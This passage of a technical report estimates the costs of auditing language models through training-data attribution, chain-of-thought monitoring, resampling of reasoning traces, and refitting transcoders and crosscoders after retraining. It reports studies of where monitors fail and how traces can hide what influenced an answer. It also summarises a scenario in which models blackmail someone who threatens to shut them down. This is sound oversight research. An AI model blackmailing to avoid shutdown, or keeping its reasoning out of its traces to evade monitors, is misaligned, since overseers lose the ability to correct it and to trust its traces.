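All four break-even numbers compare one index with another, and both indexes need the same gradient pass, so the numbers can't be used to decide whether to build an index at all. A rough calculation for OLMo-3-7B assumes that an auditor without an index needs a new 67.5-hour sweep for each batch. Two batches then take 135 hours. LoRIF takes 72 hours to prepare and 8 minutes per batch, so it saves time from the second batch onward. If the auditor can collect every question in advance and hold all the query gradients in memory, one sweep is enough and the index saves no time.

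The index needs many more questions before it saves time over a filtered search. Computing gradients for only 10,000 of the 2.2 million examples takes about 18 minutes at the same speed, so LoRIF breaks even after about 235 questions if they arrive in large batches, or about 410 if the index is read separately for each one. Including the curvature fit that filtered searches also need would lower both numbers somewhat. The break-even number grows with the corpus, because the index has to cover every passage while the filter still selects 10,000. For TrackStar's corpus of 365 million passages, it would be at least 36,500 questions.

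### The gradient pass

The gradient pass accounts for almost all of the fixed cost. For OLMo-3-7B, preparing LoGRA's index of 2.2 million fine-tuning examples took about 68 hours on one H200, including 13.5 minutes to estimate the curvature. For Apertus-70B and 3.8 million examples, preparation took 180 hours on two H200s, including 18 minutes for the curvature. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, the two indexes cost about $136 and $720. LoRIF's approximations add little to this, except for its higher-quality index for Apertus-70B, which took 20 hours longer, including 5 hours for the SVD.

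Li and colleagues kept the pass short by truncating every example to 1,024 tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 512 for Apertus-70B, so the index omits any later text. This is a serious gap for a model such as OLMo-3-7B, which is fine-tuned to reason at length, because the relevant step in a long example may come well after the first thousand tokens.

The researchers indexed only fine-tuning data and left pretraining scale to future work. The table extrapolates from their Apertus-70B measurements, assuming a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens split into 512-token passages, with the same speed and storage per passage. If the fine-tuning examples were often shorter than 512 tokens, the true cost per token is higher than the table shows.

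| | Fine-tuning data, measured | 15 trillion tokens, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 3.8 million | 29 billion |
| Gradient pass | 360 GPU-hours | 2.8 million GPU-hours |
| LoGRA index | 1.8 TiB | 15 PB |
| LoRIF index, efficient setting | 0.33 TiB | 2.8 PB |
| One reading, LoGRA | 18 minutes | 97 days |
| One reading, LoRIF | 3.7 minutes | 20 days |

The pass would cost about $5.6 million, or $370,000 per trillion tokens. Pretraining the model takes 3.5 million H100-hours by the 6-FLOP formula, which agrees with the estimate by Grosse and colleagues that a full sweep takes about as much compute as pretraining. The reading times assume a single server. Spreading the index over 100 servers would cut a reading with LoRIF to about 5 hours, but the total machine time would stay the same.

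Assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing an index at this scale would cost $300,000 a month for LoGRA and $55,000 for LoRIF. After about a year and a half, storing the LoGRA index would have cost as much as computing it.

### Faster software and gradients saved during training

Better software can speed up the gradient pass. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., September 2026) presents a library that on average processes 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest competing library. Part of the gain comes from handling each gradient either as the full matrix or as the separate vectors a and s for every token, whichever needs less arithmetic. Both forms are exact. For the example matrix, the separate vectors take less space for passages of up to about 3,300 tokens. After projection to 64 numbers per side, the limit falls to 32 tokens, so the library builds the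 small matrix instead.

The LoGRA pass on Apertus-70B in the LoRIF study was probably already reasonably fast, so dividing the 180 hours for that model by 3.2 would be a mistake. On a model with 72 billion weights and four H200s, dattri-LLM scored 8.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second by plain gradient similarity, or about 1,100 tokens per second per GPU. The LoGRA pass reached up to 1,500, depending on the length of the examples. This comparison is rough because the workloads differ and dattri-LLM's timing covers only 512 sequences. The speed-up is more relevant to users of slower libraries. On a model with half a billion weights, dattri-LLM ran projected EK-FAC at 337 sequences per second, compared with 8.3 for Kronfluence, an older library that works with full-size factors.

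The library can also save gradients during training. Training computes gradients anyway, so a developer could avoid much of the separate pass. However, each saved gradient is computed with the weights at that step, whereas LoGRA and LoRIF compare gradients computed with the finished model. The saved gradients suit methods that follow the whole course of training. Only the developer has them, so an outside auditor would still have to run the separate pass.

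### From no reusable work to almost all of it

Even methods that answer the same question differ in how much of their work can be reused. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the one-off and per-query costs of attribution methods for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A training image's gradient depends on the noise level, so N images at M noise levels require N × M gradients.

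To test accuracy, they removed the training images that a method ranked highest for a set of generated images, retrained the model and generated the images again from the same noise. The accuracy below measures how reliably this changed the generated images more than removing the same number of training images at random. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation. The times are for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, on one H100.

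| Method | One-off time | Stored | Main work for each query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (image similarity) | 98 seconds | 0.10 GB | One pass through an image encoder | 0.61 |
| DAS (projected gradients) | 18.1 hours | 3.3 GB | M gradients | 0.76 |
| TIDE (learned embeddings) | 3.8 hours | 0.15 GB | M forward passes | 0.86 |
| TID (full gradients) | 1.7 hours | 2.4 GB | M gradients, plus a share of N × M | 0.84 |
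| MUCS (unlearning) | None | None | A finetuning run, then N × M forward passes | 0.87 |

For each query, MUCS finetunes the model to forget the generated image, then checks which training images the altered model reconstructs less well. None of this work can be reused for other queries, so MUCS has no fixed cost and its average cost per query doesn't fall with more queries. It was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10, though its lead over TIDE was within the margin of error.

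Like EK-FAC, TID saves the curvature but recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, because storing them at 32 noise levels would take about a petabyte, even for 50,000 small images. TIDE avoids the recomputation by training a small network to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. It stores a short vector for each training image and noise level, and a query then takes milliseconds. If recomputing TID's gradients takes about as long as its 1.7 hours of preparation, TIDE takes less total time than TID from the second batch of queries onward.

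DAS, which stores projected gradients much as LoGRA does, takes almost five times as long to prepare as TIDE, but it was less accurate on all three datasets that Liu and colleagues tested. They used only image models, the largest trained on about 118,000 pictures, so it remains unclear whether a learned index would do as well on the text of a language model.

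## What it costs to read a reasoning trace

Reading a trace needs almost no setup because the model has already written the text. An auditor who has the traces can send each one to another language model with a short prompt, such as "Did the model rely on the hint? Quote the evidence". The auditor doesn't need the original model's weights or training data. Most of the work comes when the auditor wants to know how often the second model is right, or whether the reasons in the trace led to the answer.

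### The price of one reading

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The marginal cost of one reading is therefore

m = T p_in + v p_out

where T is the number of tokens in the trace, v is the number in the monitor's verdict, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. The monitor's prompt adds a little to T. The examples below assume illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 10,000-token trace with a 200-token verdict then costs 2 cents to read and 0.2 cents to judge. A million such traces cost $22,000.

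If the monitor reasons for 2,000 tokens before deciding, the cost rises to 4 cents per trace. A small open model costs much less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 32 billion weights, as its main monitor. At 2 FLOPs per weight per token, reading 10,000 tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 1.3 seconds on an H100 at half its theoretical speed. Reading a million traces would take about 360 H100-hours, or $720 at $2 an hour, and writing the verdicts would add to that.

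A person reads far more slowly. Ten thousand tokens are about 7,500 English words, which take half an hour to read at an assumed 250 words per minute. At $100 an hour, reading one trace costs $50 and reading a million costs $50 million, over 2,000 times the monitor's $22,000. The assumed speed suits ordinary prose, so a trace full of algebra would take longer.

Human time can still be the largest expense when the behaviour is rare. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its model redo steps from internal coding sessions, and a monitor graded each result for misalignment from 0 to 4. It gave grade 3 to 0.01% of them. At that rate, an auditor needs about 10,000 readings, which cost $220, to find one case. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, it also produces 100 false alarms. Checking these by hand at half an hour each takes 50 hours and costs $5,000, so reducing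 false alarms would save more than switching to a cheaper monitor.

Storing a million traces of this length takes about 40 GB, which costs less than a dollar a month at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. Getting access to traces can be harder. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend publishing internal traces, because public scrutiny could push developers to train models to write presentable ones. An outside auditor may therefore need the developer's cooperation to read them.

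### What it takes to trust the monitor

A monitor's verdicts are of little use until someone has checked them against known cases. To test its coding monitor, OpenAI labelled 21 real internal transcripts as grade 3 and ran the monitor on each ten times. The monitor gave grade 3 or higher in 97.6% of those runs, and in 69% of runs on another 63 transcripts that the company considered borderline. At half an hour per transcript, labelling all 84 would take 42 hours and cost $4,200, as much as 190,000 machine readings. If the company found the 21 transcripts with an earlier monitor, the 97.6% doesn't account for any cases that monitor missed.

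The monitor's prompt also needs work. To test how the monitor handles unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one category at a time from its instructions and had it grade examples of that category again. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the grade 3 cases, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half. Human reviewers mainly look at grades 3 and 4, so they would miss more than half of these cases. A new kind of behaviour therefore needs its own instructions and labelled cases. Preparing them is part of b, the cost of preparing one behaviour for audit. Unlike the cost of a shared set of prompts, this cost doesn't cancel out when an auditor compares trace reading with another method.

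Rewriting the monitor's prompt doesn't always help. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered medical questions that came with an extra field of evidence, and the monitor had to decide whether the model had made meaningful use of that evidence. The monitor could see the correct answer. When the model considered that answer in its trace but chose another, the monitor sometimes treated the correct answer as the model's choice. OpenAI told the monitor to work out the model's final answer first, but this helped only slightly. The company had also stopped using two other tests, one because the monitor and the grader didn't match and one because the grading was unreliable. The labour spent on such tests is also part of the fixed cost.

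### Measuring monitorability

A developer can also test how informative a model's traces are in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- **Intervention:** The tester changes something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
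- **Process:** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** The tester can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor predicts the property from the trace.

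The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each group right scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests have no direct record of the true cases. If a model gives the hinted answer, nobody can observe what it would have answered in the same run without the hint, a problem that *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets out in causal terms. Testers instead compare how often the answer appears with the hint (p₁) and without it (p₀). Of the hinted answers that appear with the hint, at least this share must be due to it:

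R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by dividing its flag rate on those answers by R and capping the result at 1. If the hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%, R is 0.6, and a monitor that flags 45% of these answers scores 0.75. But a monitor that flags 60% of all runs at random would score 1, because the score depends only on how many runs the monitor flags. Multiplying by the share of correct non-flags, as g-mean² does, would lower the random monitor's score to about 0.4.

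These comparisons need many runs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes taking 30 samples with the intervention and 30 without for each problem. The tester has to pay to generate these traces as well as read them, at 10 cents per 10,000-token trace. A test with 100 problems needs 6,000 traces, which cost $600 to generate and $132 to read. If all 24 environments had the same design and size, one round would cost about $17,600, and testing several levels of reasoning effort would multiply that.

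Even with 30 samples, random variation will make a hint that has no effect look effective about half the time. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, requiring the estimate to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the rest. Their earlier method had shown monitorability falling late in one training run. With the new filter, too few problems passed for any score to be reliable, and the apparent fall was noise. The filter is strict enough that, with 18 samples on each side, a rise from 20% to 50% passes only about half the time. Detecting an effect half as large equally often would take about four times as many samples.

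OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the trace was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final answers, though OpenAI gives no single overall figure for the gain. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Results also varied by behaviour. Scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether traces reveal that a model is trying to please the user, while GPT-5.5 scored 96% on the medical test with the evidence field, even though the monitor made mistakes on that test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again reports a substantial advantage for monitors that can read traces, although Astra's traces are less informative than its predecessor's at most trace lengths.

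OpenAI also found that giving monitors more reasoning effort improved their predictions faster when they could see the trace than when they saw only actions. An auditor can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way, and give the monitor the new trace as well. With the original 10,000 tokens in context and a 500-token reply, this adds about 2.6 cents, slightly more than doubling the cost of a reading. The auditor can limit follow-up questions to suspicious cases. Predictions improved less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, so an auditor without access to traces would gain less.

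### The monitorability tax

A developer can make traces more informative by running a smaller model at higher reasoning effort. The smaller model reaches similar capability to a larger one by writing out more of its reasoning, which takes more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the smaller model's slight loss of capability compared with a large model that spends the same extra computation on longer reasoning.

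OpenAI studied the trade-off in a family of models spanning a factor of 100 in pretraining compute. It marked some compute multipliers on a chart but gave no overall figure for the tax. It trained each model only once, so differences between training runs could affect the comparison. It measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the areas it had trained the models in.

As an invented example of budgeting for the tax, suppose a model with 100 billion weights answers after 1,000 tokens, and one with 25 billion weights needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the smaller model uses 25 × 6,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 1.5 times as much. If the larger model's answer costs 1 cent and prices follow computation, the smaller model's costs 1.5 cents, and the tax is the half-cent difference. Reading the longer trace also costs more,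 1.4 cents instead of 0.4.

The developer pays the tax on every answer, including those nobody audits. For 100 million answers, the tax is $500,000. If auditors read a million of them, it adds 50 cents to each reading, over 30 times the cost of the reading itself. The cost of monitoring every answer also grows with use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no amount.

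### When a trace counts as an explanation

A trace can be useful without recording the whole computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the working. They therefore test monitorability rather than complete faithfulness, which is harder to measure. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sets a similar standard, which is whether the monitor can tell if something was a key factor in the answer.

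Traces sometimes fail this standard without looking suspicious. In another medical test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a patient's own diagnosis. In its traces, the model discussed the diagnosis warily, often wondered whether it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. The monitor reasonably concluded that the model hadn't used it. But across many runs, the model chose the patient's diagnosis more often when it was in the prompt. No single trace revealed this influence, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

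The Frontier Model Forum expects monitoring to work best when a harmful act requires complex reasoning, because the model probably has to write that reasoning down. This is plausible, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports failures even when the model needed its trace to reach the answer. A model can write down the steps it needs without recording why it chose them.

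Reading a trace also gives limited information about which steps mattered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) finds that the text alone doesn't reliably distinguish important steps from removable ones. Small classifiers trained on the model's activations do better, but they need access to the model's internals. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) finds that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. Reasons that first appear after that point are unlikely to have caused the answer.

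### Resampling from each sentence

An auditor can test whether a sentence matters by cutting the trace just before it and letting the model continue differently. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. They generated 100 new continuations, called rollouts, from the point before a sentence and another 100 with the sentence left in place. A sentence is important if the two sets of final answers differ. From the first set, they counted only rollouts that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, since a paraphrase reveals little about the sentence's effect. Planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than calculations.

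For a trace with S sentences and R rollouts from each, the model rewrites about half the trace per rollout, so the total is

R S / 2 trace lengths

The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Running 100 rollouts per sentence on a trace of that size generates about 30 million tokens, or about 7,200 times the trace's length. The table applies the illustrative prices to one such trace, assuming that each forced answer takes 20 tokens and that the model processes the text before each cut only once.

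| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trace once | 4,208 | 200 | $0.01 |
| Hide each sentence in turn | 607,000 | None | $1.21 |
| Force 100 early answers after each sentence | 303,000 | 288,000 | $3.50 |
| One rollout from each sentence | 303,000 | 303,000 | $3.64 |
| 100 rollouts from each sentence | 303,000 | 30 million | $304 |

Full resampling costs about 29,000 times as much as one reading. Longer traces have more sentences and longer rollouts, so the cost grows with the square of the length, and a 10,000-token trace would cost about $1,700. Running a small model on rented hardware is much cheaper. For the 14-billion-weight model, 30 million tokens take about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is half an hour on an H100 at half its theoretical speed. GPUs usually run well below that speed when generating text. An auditor can also stop resampling at the point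 in the trace where almost all rollouts give the same answer.

Tests that use less compute can miss the important step. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20, overlooking a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number through decimal, which led to the correct answer of 19. Accuracy across rollouts rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal this rise, because it hadn't done the conversion yet. Scalena and colleagues' method, which reads the model's current answer after each step, probably has the same weakness.

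Hiding a sentence means blocking later tokens from attending to it and measuring how the model's predictions change. This requires access to the weights, and its results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also avoids the computation that resampling requires, by fitting a causal model to the effects of interventions on the trace.

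Resampling can show that the seemingly obvious reading of a trace is wrong. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where they blackmail someone who threatens to shut them down. The traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a monitor would naturally report as the motive. Resampling showed that these sentences had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more.

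This result took extra work because models often restate an idea after the auditor removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, which took only one to four attempts for self-preservation. Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take less work, but such edits had little effect on the models' decisions. Replacements that the model generated had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

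Sometimes no single sentence in a trace shows what caused the model's answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, each of which would look reasonable to a reader.

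For a recurring decision, an auditor can spread the rollouts over many traces. When Macar and colleagues studied how a model screens job applicants, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and took only one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects, finding, for example, that sentences calling the applicant overqualified strongly favoured rejection. For 500 traces of 144 sentences each, this method requires generating about 36,500 trace lengths, five times as many as resampling one trace intensively. But the auditor can use the averages to interpret later traces about the same decision, so most of the computation is done only once per behaviour.

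## What must be rebuilt when the model is retrained

How much must be refit depends mainly on how the developer made the new version. Light fine-tuning adjusts an existing model on a fairly small set of examples. Long reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model for good answers over thousands of updates. Continued pretraining trains the existing weights on a large amount of new text. A new base model starts from random weights and often has a different size or architecture.

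A new base model usually breaks old tools. A transcoder built for a residual stream of width 2,304 can't run on one of width 3,584, and the software stops with an error. The other three changes leave every matrix the same size, so old tools still run, which makes them riskier to use. An outdated transcoder can produce a graph that looks as plausible as one from a current transcoder. An auditor who reuses a transcoder therefore has to test whether it is still accurate for every new version of the model, even if the transcoder itself never needs changing.

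### Old features in a fine-tuned model

Most published tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a model's activations at one layer from features. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, both at a middle layer. When they replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss on ordinary text rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with its own SAE and to 1.80 with the base model's SAE.

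By that measure, the old SAE was almost as good as a new one. But it used more active features per token (126, compared with 101 for the new one) and reproduced less of the variance in the activations (61%, compared with 69%). Someone tracing circuits with the old SAE would have more features to read and larger errors.

When applied to the other model, both SAEs also failed on a small group of activations with unusually large values. These made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and at the marker that opens a text. Kissane and colleagues excluded them from the comparison above because the errors spread to later tokens. An auditor has to include them because almost every prompt begins with that marker.

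The results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the SAE did not transfer on Gemma v1 2B. Gemma's base and chat weights differ far more than is usual for a fine-tuned model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found strong degradation on Gemma and reasonable results on Mistral, although some individual features may survive on Gemma even where the SAE as a whole does badly. Comparing two sets of weights takes almost no computation, so an auditor who has both can get an early warning that an SAE may not transfer. Three models are too few to establish how large a difference prevents transfer.

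Whether an SAE must be retrained also depends on the depth of its layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, SAEs from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, but at the deepest layer they did not. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and applied it to post-trained versions of that model. An attribution graph can't be limited to a middle layer, because it has to cover the last layers, where the output is determined.

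### Why transcoders are a harder case

No published study appears to have applied a cross-layer transcoder from one model version to a later one and measured how well it worked. The SAE results probably overstate how well a transcoder would transfer. An SAE only has to reproduce activations, so it keeps working as long as the activations look similar. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself, so if fine-tuning changes the MLP's weights, the old transcoder is wrong even when the MLP's inputs are unchanged.

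*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from a reasoning model. As a baseline, the paper combines the fine-tuned model's attention and embeddings with the base model's MLPs. This hybrid's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's 28.5% of the time. On reasoning benchmarks, the hybrid's answers were about as short as the base model's and only slightly more accurate.

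A flawless transcoder of the base model would behave exactly like the base model's MLPs. The hybrid therefore shows that even a perfect old transcoder would miss almost all of the new model's reasoning behaviour. In an attribution graph, the missing part would end up in the error nodes. This was a heavy fine-tune, though, and a lighter one might change the MLPs little enough for the old transcoder to be useful.

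The researchers' solution is to keep the base MLPs and train a small transcoder, called an adapter, on the difference between old and new. The adapters had 8,192 features per layer and trained on about 380 million tokens. They reduced the disagreement from 28.5% to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. Fine-tuning the base MLPs directly on the same task reached 8.5%, so the adapters captured nearly all they could have learned from that data. The adapters needed at most 10 active features per layer on an average token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder, because the change was much simpler than the full computation.

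An adapter of this size would take an estimated 11 H100-hours to train, assuming a width of 3,584 and one pass of each token through both models. The training loss also includes terms that require running the activations at each layer of one model through the remaining layers of the other. Computing all of these terms for every token would bring the total closer to 170 hours. Either figure is small next to the 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B's CLT. But an adapter explains only what fine-tuning changed, so it can help an auditor who asks why a new version started hesitating but can't explain a behaviour that the base model already had. Each new version also needs its own adapter.

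Checking an old transcoder costs an auditor much less than training a new one. Running 1 million tokens from the new version through the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take about four minutes on an H100, or 1/3,000 of the compute used to train the CLT. If the reconstruction error has jumped, the transcoder needs an update. A small average error is weaker evidence that the transcoder still works, because the behaviour under audit may occur on a tiny fraction of tokens. The auditor should also measure the error on prompts that trigger that behaviour and repeat some of the old interventions. Ten interventions at an hour of human time each would cost $1,000 at the rate assumed earlier, far more than the computation.

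### After reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features through 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned mathematics by RL. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the breaks between steps and the delimiters around formulas. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

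The RL had mainly taught the model to format its answers as required. Adding the features that RL had strengthened to the base model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 17.5%. If RL mostly makes existing features more active, a feature dictionary built before RL should still contain the features an auditor needs.

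However, Du and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all the RL checkpoints, instead of reusing an old dictionary, so that feature 4,974 would mean the same thing throughout. Their experiment shows that the representation changed little. But because the SAE's training data included activations from the new model, the experiment doesn't show how well an SAE trained only on the base model would have worked. A pooled SAE is also awkward for the auditor to budget for, because no one can fit it until the developer finishes training the model.

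*SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE during RL. It compares the features active at each token with those in other correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and uses the result to decide how much credit the token deserves. *SAEPO* notes that accurate reconstruction and sparsity alone don't show that this comparison tracks the model's chance of success. Auditors need similar caution, because an old SAE could reconstruct a new version's activations well even if some of its features had changed meaning.

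Du and colleagues tracked a model with only about 1.5 billion weights, which they trained on a narrow task. When they continued RL for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer training changed more than the format of the answers. It remains unknown how far features drift over the much longer runs that produce frontier reasoning models.

If RL changes mainly the late layers, an auditor could refit only those. With per-layer transcoders, updating the last 6 of 26 layers means retraining 23% of the parameters. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) saves less because features from every layer write to the late ones. By calculation, the last six layers' encoders and all the decoders that write to those layers make up 39% of the CLT's parameters.

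### Updating an old transcoder

Training can also start from the old weights instead of random ones (a warm start). Kissane and colleagues trained their SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. It was then about as accurate as the SAE they had trained on the chat model from scratch with 800 million tokens, had fewer active features, and handled the unusually large activations. In tokens, the refit share was 5/800, or about 0.006.

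The researchers did not check whether the updated features were as easy to interpret as those of the SAE trained from scratch. They also made only one attempt, with untuned settings, so a better procedure might need even fewer tokens.

At the same share, the larger hypothetical CLT from earlier would cost about $3,400 instead of $550,000. That estimate is probably too low. With about 100 of 131,000 features active on each token, 5 million tokens activate each feature in the Mistral SAE 3,900 times on average. A CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token, like the one for Haiku, would activate each feature only 39 times. Matching the Mistral experiment's activations per feature would take about 490 million tokens, 3% of the original 16 billion, and cost $17,000. Even this estimate assumes that a CLT adapts as readily as a single-layer SAE.

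McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used warm starts for a whole family of models. For every SAE and transcoder they trained on the pretrained Gemma 3 models, they released a second copy fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned version. These include CLTs for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion weights). For training text, they took user prompts from public collections and had the Gemma models answer them.

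McDougall and colleagues report that training converged faster when they started from the old weights. They cite earlier work that found only a small fraction of features need replacing after instruction tuning. Their release shows that warm-starting a CLT is practical, but they don't say how many tokens the update took or compare the results with CLTs trained from scratch, so we can't tell what share of the training compute it saves.

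Another approach is a low-rank update, which freezes the old weights and trains only a small correction to each matrix. Draye and colleagues describe this as a way to adapt existing CLTs to smaller datasets, but publish no measurements of the resources it needs or the quality of the result. For one decoder matrix in their Llama transcoder, a correction of rank 16 would have about 1.1 million numbers instead of 134 million. That greatly reduces the memory needed for training, but reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, because every token still passes through the full transcoder. Most of the reduction in arithmetic would have to come from training on fewer tokens.

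A warm start also preserves the link between old and new features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared random seeds and found that transcoders trained separately share few features, even when they imitate the same model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the effect on graphs by translating a graph from one SAE's features into those of another that differed only in its random seed. The score was the share of the original graph that the translation reproduced, with 1 being a perfect copy. Pairing features one to one scored 0.22, and writing each feature as a combination of up to 32 others raised the score to 0.57.

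An auditor who retrains the transcoder from scratch loses the old feature names and can't easily tell whether a circuit has changed. With a warm start, training begins from the old transcoder's weights, so feature 4,000 in the new transcoder starts as a copy of feature 4,000 in the old one, and the old name is a reasonable first guess. To estimate how many names are wrong, the auditor could check 400 random features. At a minute each, this takes under seven hours, or about $670, and gives the error rate to within about five percentage points. Renaming all 30 million features of a new transcoder by machine would take 30 million requests.

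Warm starts are harder for a new base model because its features live in a different space from the old model's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* addresses this by fitting a linear map, plus a constant shift, between the residual streams of two models. The researchers used this map to transfer an SAE from a small model to a larger one as a starting point, which reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by up to 50%. The approach could also help with a new generation of models, but the only figure is for SAEs, and the saving may be smaller if the developer changes the training data as well as the model's size.

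### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at the same time. Each feature j reads the activations of both:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + e′ⱼ · h′ + bⱼ)

Here h and h′ are the activations of the old and new models on the same token, eⱼ and e′ⱼ are the feature's encoder vectors for those models, bⱼ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The feature also has a decoder vector for each model. If only one model's decoder vector is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the other model.

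A crosscoder trained on two versions of a model shows an auditor directly what retraining added or removed, but each comparison needs a new crosscoder. Each feature has twice as many encoder and decoder weights as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), so training takes about twice as much compute for the same number of features and tokens. Comparing each of five versions with the next takes four crosscoders, or about as much compute as eight SAEs. Comparing every pair takes ten crosscoders, or about as much as 20 SAEs.

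One crosscoder can also cover several versions of a model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one to compare a base model with a supervised fine-tune and an RL-trained version. This takes about as much training as three SAEs, while two separate pairwise crosscoders would take about as much as four. But when a fourth version arrives, the auditor has to retrain the crosscoder or leave that version out. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pretraining checkpoints to follow how linguistic features emerge and consolidate. It is the closest work to continued pretraining, but it compares checkpoints rather than measuring how much refitting an old transcoder needs.

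Apparent differences between the old and new models need checking. A common sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, so shrinking one vector lowers the penalty. This can make a shared feature look unique to the new model, a problem that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses. Text formatting can also complicate the comparison. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, the researchers suspected that some chat features respond mainly to the special tokens around a user's message. They decided against adding those tokens for the chat model alone, because the two models would then have received different text.

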